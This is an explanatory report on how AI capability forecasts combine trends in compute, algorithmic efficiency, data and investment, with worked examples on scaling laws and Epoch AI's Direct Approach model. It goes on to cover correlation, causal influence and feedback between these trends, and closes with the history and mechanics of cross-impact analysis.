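# Modeling interactions among compute, algorithmic and data trends in AI capability forecasts

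## How forecasts of AI capability are built from input trends

A forecast of AI capability estimates what AI systems will be able to do by some date, or when they will reach a particular capability. One large group of these forecasts starts from the resources that developers put into AI models. The forecaster measures how fast each resource has grown, extends each trend, multiplies the results together and converts the product into a level of performance. Multiplying the trends is valid only if a change in one doesn't affect the others, and there are reasons to doubt that. For example, a lab that can afford fewer chips has less compute to train its next model, and it also runs fewer of the experiments that lead to better methods. Cross-impact analysis, a family of methods dating from the 1960s, uses people's judgments about such influences to adjust forecasts.

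Most forecasts of AI capability are based on four inputs: compute, algorithmic efficiency, data and investment. Compute is the arithmetic used to train, run and experiment on AI models, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP); training compute is the part used to train one model. Algorithmic efficiency rises as better methods reduce the training compute needed to reach a given performance. Data are the text and other material a model learns from, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Investment affects capability through the other three inputs. The compute that a dollar buys depends on the chips available at the time, so forecasters usually project spending and the price of computation separately.

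### Effective compute

Forecasters combine compute and algorithms in a quantity called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. For example, if 2027 methods need a sixth of the training compute that 2026 methods needed to reach the same performance, a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2027 counts as 6 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute relative to 2026.

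Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add, and forecasters quote growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, per year. Take a year in which training compute grows 4× and algorithmic efficiency grows 6×, rates chosen here for illustration:

- compute: log10(4) = 0.60 OOM
- algorithmic efficiency: log10(6) = 0.78 OOM
- effective compute: log10(24) = 1.38 OOM

Three such years give 4.14 OOMs, or nearly 14,000×. If compute growth drops to 2× a year, the yearly sum becomes 0.30 + 0.78 = 1.08 OOMs, with the 0.78 unchanged. By adding the two terms, the forecaster assumes that slower compute growth would not affect the 0.78. This is an assumption about how research works, and the arithmetic does not guarantee it.

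### From compute to error

Effective compute is still an input. To get from there to performance, many forecasters use a scaling law, a fitted formula that gives a model's error from its size, training data and compute. The best-known one comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 along with a language model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average error that a language model makes in predicting the next token of a text. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e^L, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for it as a common measure across developers. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited N and D, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A and B set the size of the two avoidable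 parts of the error, and the exponents α and β set how fast those parts shrink as N and D grow. With the published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, multiplying N by ten divides A/N^α by 2.2, and multiplying D by ten divides B/D^β by 1.9.

Training compute in FLOP, C, is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and in about four more when the training procedure calculates how to adjust the parameter. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

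A developer with a fixed budget C has to divide it between a larger model and more data. Minimising L subject to 6ND = C makes N grow as C^(β/(α+β)), about C^0.45, and D grow as C^(α/(α+β)), about C^0.55. Quadrupling compute therefore requires 1.9 times the parameters and 2.1 times the data. The avoidable error, L − E, falls as C^−0.15, or by about 30% for each tenfold increase in compute. Because the formula already increases data with compute, a forecaster who added a separate OOM figure for data to the sum above would count the same growth twice.

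### The Direct Approach model

A 2023 model from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, is a compact example of the whole procedure. It forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, meaning what Epoch AI defines as AI whose wide use would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution. The model's first step, called the Direct Approach, estimates how much training compute such an AI would need.

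That step is based on a test of authorship. A judge reads a text token by token and tries to tell whether a human expert or a model wrote it. Each token provides a little evidence, about L − E on average, so the judge has to read more when the model's avoidable error is smaller. On this reasoning, if a model can write something as long as a scientific paper before a judge can reliably identify the author as a model, it can do that kind of work in place of the human. The forecaster picks a length of text, calculates the loss a model would need, and uses the scaling law to find the compute required to reach that loss.

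Two of the numbers in this step come from polls of Epoch AI's staff. The first is the required length, which has an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The second is a "slowdown factor", with a median of 53, which is how many times as many tokens a human judge needs as a statistically perfect one. At the median of both, a perfect judge would need to read about 400 tokens to be sure. Epoch AI calls the slowdown factor perhaps the most subjective parameter in the model.

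Epoch AI then makes two corrections to the resulting distribution. It lowers the probability of small compute requirements, because training runs of around 10^25 FLOP had not produced transformative AI. It also treats the whole estimate as a soft upper bound, since somebody may find a method that needs less compute than imitating human writing. To adjust for this, it multiplies the distance from 10^25 FLOP on a logarithmic scale by five-sevenths, so a requirement of 10^32 FLOP becomes 10^30 FLOP.

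Against this requirement the model sets three projected inputs:

- **Investment.** The largest training run of 2023 costs $61 million. Spending then grows by 146% to 246% a year (80% range) until it nears a ceiling, a share of gross world product somewhere between 0.0137% and 1.46%.
- **Hardware.** A dollar bought about 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2023. The figure rises with the speed of the best chips, plus a gain from specialised designs.
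- **Algorithmic efficiency.** The starting point is the record in computer vision, 0.4 OOM a year. The model multiplies this by a factor for how much faster or slower progress might be in the systems that matter, and growth fades as efficiency nears a limit.

Physical compute is spending times FLOP per dollar. For 2023, this is $61 million × 4 × 10^17, or about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Multiplying by the algorithmic gain gives effective compute. The program draws one value for every uncertain parameter, steps forward a year at a time, and checks whether effective compute exceeds the requirement. It repeats this many times, and the share of runs that have exceeded the requirement by a given year is the forecast probability for that year. With Epoch AI's default settings, the result was 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The median date was 2029, with a 10% probability of a date before about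 2025 and a 10% probability of one after 2084.

The model includes no separate trend for data. Data appear only as D in the scaling law, on the assumption that developers will find enough.

Epoch AI's appendix gives each parameter its own distribution and states no correlations between them. Formulas link some quantities: world output limits spending, and faster progress in chips shortens the period over which a buyer spreads a chip's cost. But nothing links spending, hardware and algorithms to one another, so the spread of algorithmic progress is the same in simulated futures where training budgets triple every year as in those where they barely grow.

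Epoch AI draws even the constants of the scaling law separately. It centres A on 306 (Hoffmann and colleagues reported 406) and gives α a standard deviation of 0.05. In a fitted curve, errors in A and α tend to offset each other, because a curve with larger values of both passes through much the same points. Separate draws lose this offset. This matters because, at a trillion parameters, a change of one standard deviation in α alone changes the A/N^α term by a factor of four.

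The appendix has older input ranges than the main text, which matters for anyone rerunning the model. It lists spending growth of 34% to 91% a year, a range Epoch AI replaced in October 2023. The revision more than doubled the midpoint, from about 0.21 to 0.47 orders of magnitude a year.

Epoch AI calls its model "fundamentally extrapolative". It warns that such models can give wider distributions than models that represent the economics behind the trends, and can overstate the chance of especially long timelines.

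The design follows an earlier model, Biological Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra built in 2020 at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra also compared a compute requirement with projections of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. The main difference is that Cotra based the requirement on several biological comparisons, including the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood and the computation performed by all of evolution. Cotra weighted these by judgment and arrived at a median date of around 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that compute-centric models now place their central estimates for human-level AI in the 2030s. It calls for independent bodies to stress-test such models, as happens in climate modelling.

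### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, covers the broadest set of input trends. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, updated in November 2026, has more recent hardware figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) uses benchmark scores to estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

| Input | Growth per year | OOMs per year | Source |
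|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest models | 4–5× | 0.60–0.70 | Epoch AI |
| Size of training datasets | 2.7× | 0.43 | Epoch AI |
| Installed capacity of leading AI chips, long trend | 2.3× | 0.36 | Epoch AI |
| Compute capacity, latest year | 2.6× | 0.41 | Epoch AI |
| Revenue of leading AI labs | 3× | 0.48 | Epoch AI |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 6× | 0.78 | Ho and colleagues |

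The rates in the table cannot all continue. Training runs have been growing about twice as fast as the stock of chips, which was possible because one leading run used only around 2.5% of installed capacity. If both keep growing at their long-run rates, a single run would need every leading AI chip in the world within five to seven years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* describes a similar limit for the top labs, whose growth will depend on total production once they hold a much larger share of the world's compute. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production would take dramatic economic changes.

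The figure for algorithmic efficiency is less solid than the others, partly because it combines gains from better algorithms and better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts any reduction in the training compute needed for a given capability as algorithmic progress, and concedes that the term is probably a misnomer. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the two sources. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. If these reductions multiply, the total is about 44× in six years, or 1.9× a year, far short of sixfold.

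Patel and Han acknowledge that small public experiments are a weak guide to frontier labs. They note that careful data filtering may matter less for large models, and that the main value of model research may have been to make very large training runs possible. Their test also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Still, the result means that data can appear in a forecast twice, through its quantity in the scaling law and its quality in the algorithmic trend.

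By contrast, evidence from inside a frontier lab suggests that the algorithmic trend is large. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities over the past few years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. By comparison, 4–5× yearly growth from Epoch AI's 2023 starting point would put the largest run of 2026 at 1.5 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP, at least fifteen times higher. The two figures can both be right, because Epoch AI's trend follows the largest run at any developer and, as a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out, "most" does not rule out Anthropic's biggest models having used more. But a forecaster who inferred Claude's capabilities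 from training compute alone would have underestimated them.

Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two statements are consistent once training compute is distinguished from research compute, which is spent on experiments to find better methods. Labs still need enormous amounts of research compute, along with compute for synthetic data and reinforcement learning. It is unclear from Kaplan's account how much of the algorithmic progress would have happened with less research compute. *AI in 2030* takes the view that developing algorithmic innovations depends on growing compute, but lists this as a key uncertainty.

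The new disclosures also bear on the last step of these forecasts, which predicts capability from loss. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report by 机器之心 on Kaplan's post, gives figures for three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. All three had the same loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The gains came after pretraining, in stages that the scaling law for L does not cover.

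In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures and found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Capability scores did not speed up as much, as 机器之心 also reported. A forecast that extended the 2022–2025 trend in loss would have missed this acceleration, but one that included it and converted loss into capability at the old rate would have overestimated capability.

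### Models that already link the inputs

Forecasts commonly treat input trends as independent for simplicity, but some modellers have dropped this assumption. Epoch AI contrasts its Direct Approach with a model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes over part of the research that improves chips and algorithms. In Epoch AI's later model, GATE, the economic gains from AI pay for further investment.

A smaller example shows what such a link looks like in a formula. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

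(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

where the labour may be human or AI. Halving research compute while labour stays the same cuts the pace of progress by 27%; in the additive sum of OOMs, the same cut would leave algorithmic progress untouched. Tadepalli applies the equation to an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI itself accounts for 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. If AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that compute speeds up progress too. With the extra compute in the calculation, the share due to AI falls below half.

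## What it means for trends to interact

When people say that trends interact, they may mean that one affects another (causal influence), as research compute affects the pace of software progress in Greenblatt's equation. They may also mean that two trends tend to rise and fall together (statistical dependence), or that one input is worth more when there is more of another (non-additive effect). Two inputs can have any one of these relations without the other two, and each relation changes a forecast differently.

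A forecast that simply multiplies separate trends includes no interactions between them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, multiplies trends in hardware, investment and algorithms, and conservatively estimates that effective compute grows by about one order of magnitude a year.

### Statistical dependence

Two events A and B are independent if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), and statistically dependent otherwise. Suppose a forecaster gives compute and algorithmic efficiency each a 50% chance of passing a certain level by 2030. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 25%. If a surge of investment would raise both, the chance might be one third. Learning that compute had passed its level should then raise the forecaster's probability for algorithms from 50% to 67%. Cross-impact analysts ask experts for conditional probabilities of this kind.

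For quantities, the usual measure of dependence is the correlation ρ, which runs from −1 to 1. The logarithm of effective compute is the sum of two uncertain terms, and its variance is

σ² = σc² + σa² + 2ρσcσa

where σc and σa are the standard deviations of the forecasts for compute and algorithmic efficiency, in OOMs. If both are 1 OOM, the standard deviation of the total is 1.41 OOMs at ρ = 0 and 1.73 OOMs at ρ = 0.5. The range is 22% wider around the same mean. A negative correlation narrows it: at ρ = −0.5, which might happen if labs that were short of chips worked harder on efficiency, the standard deviation is 1 OOM.

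Correlation matters most for extreme outcomes. If the errors are normally distributed, raising their correlation (ρ) from 0 to 0.5 increases the chance of ending at least 2 orders of magnitude above the mean from 8% to 12%, and the chance of ending at least 2 orders of magnitude below it by the same amount. The chance of exceeding the central estimate stays at 50%. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model draws its inputs separately, which in effect sets ρ to zero.

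The ρ in the formula measures the correlation between forecast errors, meaning whether algorithmic efficiency tends to exceed its forecast when compute does. A correlation between the trends themselves doesn't show this, because any two quantities that rise over time are correlated. Compute and algorithmic efficiency have both grown for more than a decade, but their forecast errors could still be independent.

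### Causal influence

X has a causal influence on Y if changing X would change Y. *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* distinguishes this from association. X and Y are associated if we learn something about one by observing the other, whereas X causes Y if we learn something about Y by *setting* X to some value. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the probability of y when we observe x as P(y | x), and when we set x as P(y | do(x)).

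In a causal model, each variable that depends on others has an equation. To represent an intervention on X, the modeller replaces the equation for X with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains. The change then affects the variables that depend on X, but not the ones that normally determine X.

Research compute probably influences algorithmic efficiency in this way, but compute and researcher headcount can correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, point out that the same investment drives both, so both would slow if investors pulled back. But if an export ban cut off a lab's chips while its funding continued, the lab could keep hiring.

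This is why a positive correlation in past data does not give the effect of an intervention. Take the earlier numbers, with both standard deviations at 1 OOM and ρ = 0.5. At least three mechanisms could produce them:

- Investment drives both compute and algorithms.
- Compute drives algorithms, and each extra OOM of compute adds 0.5 OOM of algorithmic efficiency.
- Algorithms drive compute, and each extra OOM of algorithmic efficiency attracts the money for 0.5 OOM more compute.

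With normal errors, all three mechanisms give the same joint distribution, so a forecaster who learns that compute came in 1 OOM below expectations should lower the estimate for algorithms by 0.5 OOM in each case. But suppose a government caps compute at 1 OOM below what it would have been. If compute drives algorithms, effective compute falls by 1.5 OOMs. If the correlation comes from investment, or from algorithms attracting money, effective compute falls by only 1 OOM. Data on the correlation alone can't show which figure is right.

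*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) illustrates the problem with a shop that cannot learn from its sales data alone what would happen if it doubled a price. Customers may respond differently than they did to earlier price rises, which happened under different market conditions.

Past AI data are also hard to interpret because labs choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) analyzes how this could bias a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which inferred algorithmic progress from published models. The study assumed that algorithmic quality depends only on the year and is the same across labs. If labs with better algorithms also train on more data, the study attributes some of the gains from algorithms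 to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If those labs train on less data because their algorithms let them succeed with a smaller dataset, the study overestimates progress.

In Whitfill's simulation, true progress was 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between dataset size and unobserved algorithmic quality lowered the estimate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%. These magnitudes depend heavily on how much labs differ, which Whitfill had to assume. Ho and colleagues' estimate from real data may be too high. Their fit gives about 0.04 for β, the exponent on data in the scaling law, while a replication of the Chinchilla analysis gives about 0.37. Because the estimated rate of progress is divided by β, the gap would imply that they overstated progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the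 models in their dataset.

As remedies, Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or using an outside event that changes labs' compute without changing the quality of their algorithms. Such events may be rare, because most things that limit a lab's training compute also limit its experiments.

### Non-additive effects

An effect is non-additive if the effect of one input on capability depends on the level of another. Statisticians usually reserve the word "interaction" for this. Boulesteix, Janitza and colleagues (2014), in *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, define it through a product term in a regression:

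Y = b0 + b1X1 + b2X2 + b3X1X2

If b3 is zero, an extra unit of X1 adds b1 to Y whatever the value of X2. Otherwise it adds b1 + b3X2.

Boulesteix and colleagues stress that interaction and correlation can each occur without the other, and use a hospital as an example. A good ultrasound machine improves diagnoses only if the staff know how to use it, so machines and training interact. Trained staff and clean floors are correlated because well-run hospitals tend to have both, but they do not interact, since clean floors do not change how much the training helps.

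Whether one input changes another's effect also depends on whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. In an example from *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, a treatment raises an outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. The gain is 5 in both groups, but the outcome doubles in the first and rises by a third in the second. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that if two inputs both affect an outcome, one will modify the other's effect on at least one of these scales.

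The natural scale for AI forecasts is logarithmic, because forecasters add orders of magnitude (OOMs). Effective compute is purely additive on that scale. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 0.30 OOM to the effective compute of a training run of any size, however strongly compute and algorithms correlate.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme example of an effect that is non-additive even in logs:

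capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute, in arbitrary units. Better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. If T is 10, the same improvement leaves capability at 100. The formula exaggerates a pattern that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, where the largest algorithmic gains grow with compute scale.

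A non-additive effect can change the mean of a forecast as well as its range. Suppose that the logarithms of A and T have the same expected value, each with a standard deviation of 1 OOM. If the errors are independent, a forecaster who puts the two central estimates into the formula will overestimate the mean of log capability by 0.56 OOM, because whichever input falls short limits the benefit of the other. When effects are not additive, correlation between the errors can also change the mean. At ρ = 0.5, the overestimate shrinks to 0.40 OOM because the two inputs tend to differ less.

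Correlated inputs also make non-additive effects hard to detect. Boulesteix and colleagues explain that if no hospital buys ultrasound machines without training its staff, the data cannot show what effect the machines would have without the training. AI data have a similar gap because developers have little reason to spend a frontier budget on a ten-year-old architecture. Researchers can fill the gap by training old and new architectures side by side at several scales, though usually with a small fraction of frontier compute.

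### Feedback

Feedback is causal influence that runs in a loop. For example, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help researchers find better algorithms. The effect of research compute on algorithms is feedback only if the better algorithms in turn change how much research compute a lab has.

Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of a loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. Adding the strengths of the loops gives ε, the total elasticity of the rate of algorithmic improvement with respect to the level already reached. With human labour and compute fixed, growth slows if ε is below 1, stays exponential if ε is exactly 1, and accelerates if ε is above 1.

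To see how this changes the shape of a curve, let algorithmic efficiency start at 1 and grow at first at a rate that would double it in a year:

| ε | After 3 months | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.18 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.20 | 10.6 |

The curves are too close to distinguish with any realistic measurement after three months, but after two years the highest is nearly four times the lowest. With ε = 1.5, the formula reaches infinity just before the end of the third year, so ε could not stay at that level. Cunningham and colleagues expect that elasticities may fall as labour, compute or data become bottlenecks.

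A feedback loop can also slow a trend. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, each tenfold increase in compute adds around a year to the time between starting a project and deploying the product. Past growth in compute would then slow later growth.

### What a measured trend already contains

The best argument for extrapolating each trend separately is that the historical trends already reflect their effects on one another. Algorithmic efficiency grew about sixfold (0.78 OOM) a year while labs were rapidly adding research compute, so that rate already includes whatever the extra compute contributed. A forecaster who adds a further gain for research compute counts that contribution twice.

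A simple formula shows when the defence works. Let

ga = s + k × gc

where ga is the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency and gc the yearly growth in compute, both in OOMs. The coefficient k is how much algorithmic efficiency each extra OOM of compute brings, and s is the progress that would have happened anyway. Assume that research compute grows in step with training compute. With compute growing fourfold a year (0.60 OOM) and algorithmic efficiency sixfold (0.78 OOM), any k from 0 to 1.3 fits the past equally well if s makes up the difference:

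| k | s | Effective compute growth on the past path | Effective compute growth if compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 1.38 | 0.93 |
| 1.3 | 0 | 1.38 | 0.69 |

As long as compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the forecast is 1.38 OOMs a year whatever k is, so the forecaster can ignore k. Someone who believed k was 0.5 and added 0.30 OOM to the trend would be double counting and would get 1.68. But if compute growth falls to 2× a year, the forecast depends heavily on k. Over three years, the top row gives 3.24 OOMs and the bottom row 2.07, a 15-fold difference in effective compute.

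The model by Whitfill and colleagues corresponds to the bottom row. It forecasts METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that AI agents complete half the time. Experimental compute is the model's only input to algorithmic research, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. While compute stays on its past path, the forecast matches a straight extrapolation. An appendix adds human researchers as a second input. If the growth of compute halves and hiring does not slow, the growth of the time horizon falls by about 45%. If a drop in investment halves the growth of both, it falls by 50%, so a forecaster needs to know why compute slowed as well as by how much.

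The same test applies to non-additive effects. Suppose capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithms and T is compute. When A is greater than T, capability equals T². If T grows by 0.60 OOM a year, capability grows by 1.20 OOM, and an analyst who subtracts the growth of compute will attribute the remaining 0.60 OOM to algorithmic progress. Extrapolating from that estimate works until compute stops growing. The analyst will then forecast capability growth of 0.60 OOM a year, but capability will stay flat.

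Feedback makes extrapolation harder to defend, because it can bend a trend without any outside shock. A measured trend includes feedback only at the strength it had during the measurement period. If AI tools sped up research by a few per cent in those years and later speed it up by half, the trend reflects only the few per cent. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) raises this objection to extending METR's trend in a straight line. Automation of AI research could bend the line upward, and slower growth in compute, labour and data could bend it downward. In December 2025, the model's developers moved their median date for the full automation of coding three to five years later, mainly because they had changed how they modelled the automation of research.

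Extrapolating each trend separately is therefore safest over short periods, before the inputs or the links between them have had time to change. The defence of separate extrapolation does not hold for forecasts that reach well into the 2030s, because training runs cannot keep growing faster than the stock of chips for that long, and the growth rate of at least one must change.

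## How cross-impact analysis works

Forecasters often cannot tell from past data how strongly one input affects another, so they may have to rely on expert judgment to account for such effects. Cross-impact analysis is a way to collect that judgment and calculate with it. Experts estimate the probability of each event on a list, then estimate how each event, if it happened, would change the probability of every other. A computer uses their answers to simulate many possible futures and counts how often each event happens.

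### From a game to a computer program

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis in 1966. In *Cross-Impact Method*, Gordon (1994) traces it to the question of whether people can base forecasts on their perceptions of how future events may interact. The method was partly a response to criticism of Delphi, a technique in which experts make separate estimates, see the group's answers anonymously and then estimate again. According to Schindler (1979), in *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Gordon and Helmer began by assuming that most events are connected in some way and that people can estimate the connections.

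The first application was a game called Future, which Gordon and Helmer made for Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company. The company gave away many thousands of copies as a promotion. Each card described a future event and gave its probability, based mostly on the designers' judgment. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event occurred. If it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the probabilities of other events. For example, event 12 might become 10 per cent more likely and event 53 might become 15 per cent less likely. Players could also "invest" in an event to make it more probable. Sometimes the best investment was in an event that nobody wanted for its own sake but that made the desired one more likely.

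In 1968 Gordon and his colleague Hayward programmed the method at the University of California, Los Angeles, scoring each impact from −10 to +10. The program took the events in random order, decided whether each one occurred, and adjusted the probabilities of those still undecided. It repeated this a thousand times, and the share of runs in which an event occurred became its new probability.

The adjustment followed a quadratic formula. With impacts rescaled to run from −1 to +1, as in Schindler's account, it amounts to

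new P = P + s × P × (1 − P)

where P is the current probability of the affected event and s is the impact, which shrinks if the event causing it comes late in the forecast period. The formula keeps every probability between 0 and 1, but it also limits how far one event can move another. As Selwyn Enzer, another early developer of the method, pointed out, no event could raise a 20% probability above 36%. In addition, an event that failed to occur had no effect on the others, which Gordon and Hayward themselves considered an oversimplification.

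They tried the program on a past decision, the deployment of the Minuteman missile, and on the future of transport. They supplied all the estimates themselves. Among the modes of transport, the probability of fast underground trains rose the most.

Other versions soon followed. The Institute for the Future, a research organisation, issued *The Use of Cross-Impact Matrices for Forecasting and Planning* (Rochberg, Gordon and Helmer, 1970) in April 1970 and *Research on Cross-Impact Techniques with Applications to Selected Problems in Economics* (Gordon, Rochberg and Enzer, 1970) that August. In 1972 Norman Dalkey brought conditional probabilities into the matrix, and *A Note on Cross-impact Analysis* (Amara, 1972) proposed a calculus for events whose order matters. By 1974 there were also versions for trends and for building scenarios. The method had spread well beyond its inventors by 1976,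 when two statisticians challenged its use of probability.

### Events, probabilities and impacts

An analyst begins by choosing a list of events, usually from a literature search and interviews with experts. Most studies use between 10 and 40. The analysis leaves out any influence not on the list. Enzer recommended events that are important to the decision, uncertain, and causally related. Each event also has to be specific enough for people to agree later on whether it happened. For an AI forecast, "a developer trains a model with more than 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028" is specific enough, but "compute grows rapidly" is too vague.

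Experts then estimate each event's marginal probability, usually called the initial probability in this literature. Next, they answer one question for every ordered pair of events: "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?"

Gordon illustrates the result with four unnamed events:

| Affected event | Initial probability | If event 1 occurs | If event 2 occurs | If event 3 occurs | If event 4 occurs |
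|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 1 | 0.25 | – | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Event 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Event 3 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 | – | 0.55 |
| Event 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | – |

For example, if event 2 occurs, the probability of event 1 rises from 0.25 to 0.60.

### Limits on the answers

The initial probabilities restrict what the experts can consistently say about impacts. In Gordon's example, event n has a probability of 0.50 and event m has a probability of 0.60. Out of 100 hypothetical futures, n happens in 50 and m in 60. Since 50 + 60 = 110, the two must happen together in at least 10 futures, so an expert cannot consistently say that n never happens when m does.

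The general limits come from splitting the probability of event 1 into the futures where event 2 occurs and those where it does not:

P1 = P2 × P(1|2) + (1 − P2) × P(1|not 2)

Solving for P(1|2) gives

P(1|2) = [P1 − (1 − P2) × P(1|not 2)] / P2

The unknown P(1|not 2) must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives the largest possible value of P(1|2), and setting it to 1 gives the smallest:

(P1 − 1 + P2)/P2 ≤ P(1|2) ≤ P1/P2

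A limit below 0 becomes 0, and a limit above 1 becomes 1. In Gordon's example, the lower limit is (0.50 − 1 + 0.60)/0.60 = 0.17 and the upper limit is 0.50/0.60 = 0.83.

Suppose an expert answers 0.10. Gordon would return the problem to the participants, who may decide they misjudged either the impact or the initial probability of n. He considers this kind of learning one of the main benefits of the exercise. Enzer preferred to correct the answer automatically by moving it to the nearest permitted value, here 0.17. That is quicker, but it assumes the initial probabilities are right and the impact is wrong.

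The limits are often too wide to rule out much. If one event has a probability of 0.15 and another has a probability of 0.20, the probability of the second given the first can be anything from 0 to 1.

### One run by hand

Gordon's 1994 version replaces the quadratic formula with odds ratios. The odds of an event are P/(1 − P), so a probability of 0.25 corresponds to odds of 0.33, and a probability of 0.60 to odds of 1.50. If event 2 raises the probability of event 1 from 0.25 to 0.60, it multiplies the odds by 1.50/0.33, or 4.5. Odds can rise without limit while the probability stays below 1, so a large impact can greatly raise the probability of even an unlikely event. For example, multiplying the odds by 20 raises a probability of 0.20 to 0.83.

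An event that fails to occur also has an effect. The analyst can calculate it from the equation used for the limits. In the four-event matrix, the probability of event 3 without event 4 is

(0.75 − 0.50 × 0.55)/0.50 = 0.95

which means odds of 19. The initial odds of event 3 are 3, so the absence of event 4 multiplies them by 6.33.

For each run, the program picks an undecided event at random and draws a random number between 0 and 1. The event occurs if the number is below its probability. The program then adjusts the odds of the remaining events and picks another. Here is one run, with random numbers chosen for illustration:

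| Event tested | Probability | Random number | Result | New odds of event 1 | New odds of event 3 | New odds of event 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 0.33 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Event 2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | occurs | 0.33 × 4.5 = 1.50 | 3.00 × 0.5 = 1.50 | 1.00 × 1.22 = 1.22 |
| Event 4 | 0.55 | 0.72 | does not occur | 1.50 × 1 = 1.50 | 1.50 × 6.33 = 9.50 | – |
| Event 3 | 0.90 | 0.44 | occurs | 1.50 × 0.53 = 0.79 | – | – |
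| Event 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 | occurs | – | – | – |

The run ends with events 1, 2 and 3 occurring and event 4 not occurring.

Each step in the table multiplies the *current* odds, so the effects of earlier events build up. Gordon's written instructions are to multiply the *initial* odds, which, taken literally, would erase all earlier effects with each new event. Event 1 would then have odds of 0.33 × 0.53 = 0.18 when tested, a probability of 0.15, and the same random number would mean that it did not occur. Updating the current odds is the more sensible reading and matches Enzer's rule, which Schindler describes as "constant change of odds". Under this rule, the occurrence of B multiplies the odds of A by the same factor whatever has already happened.

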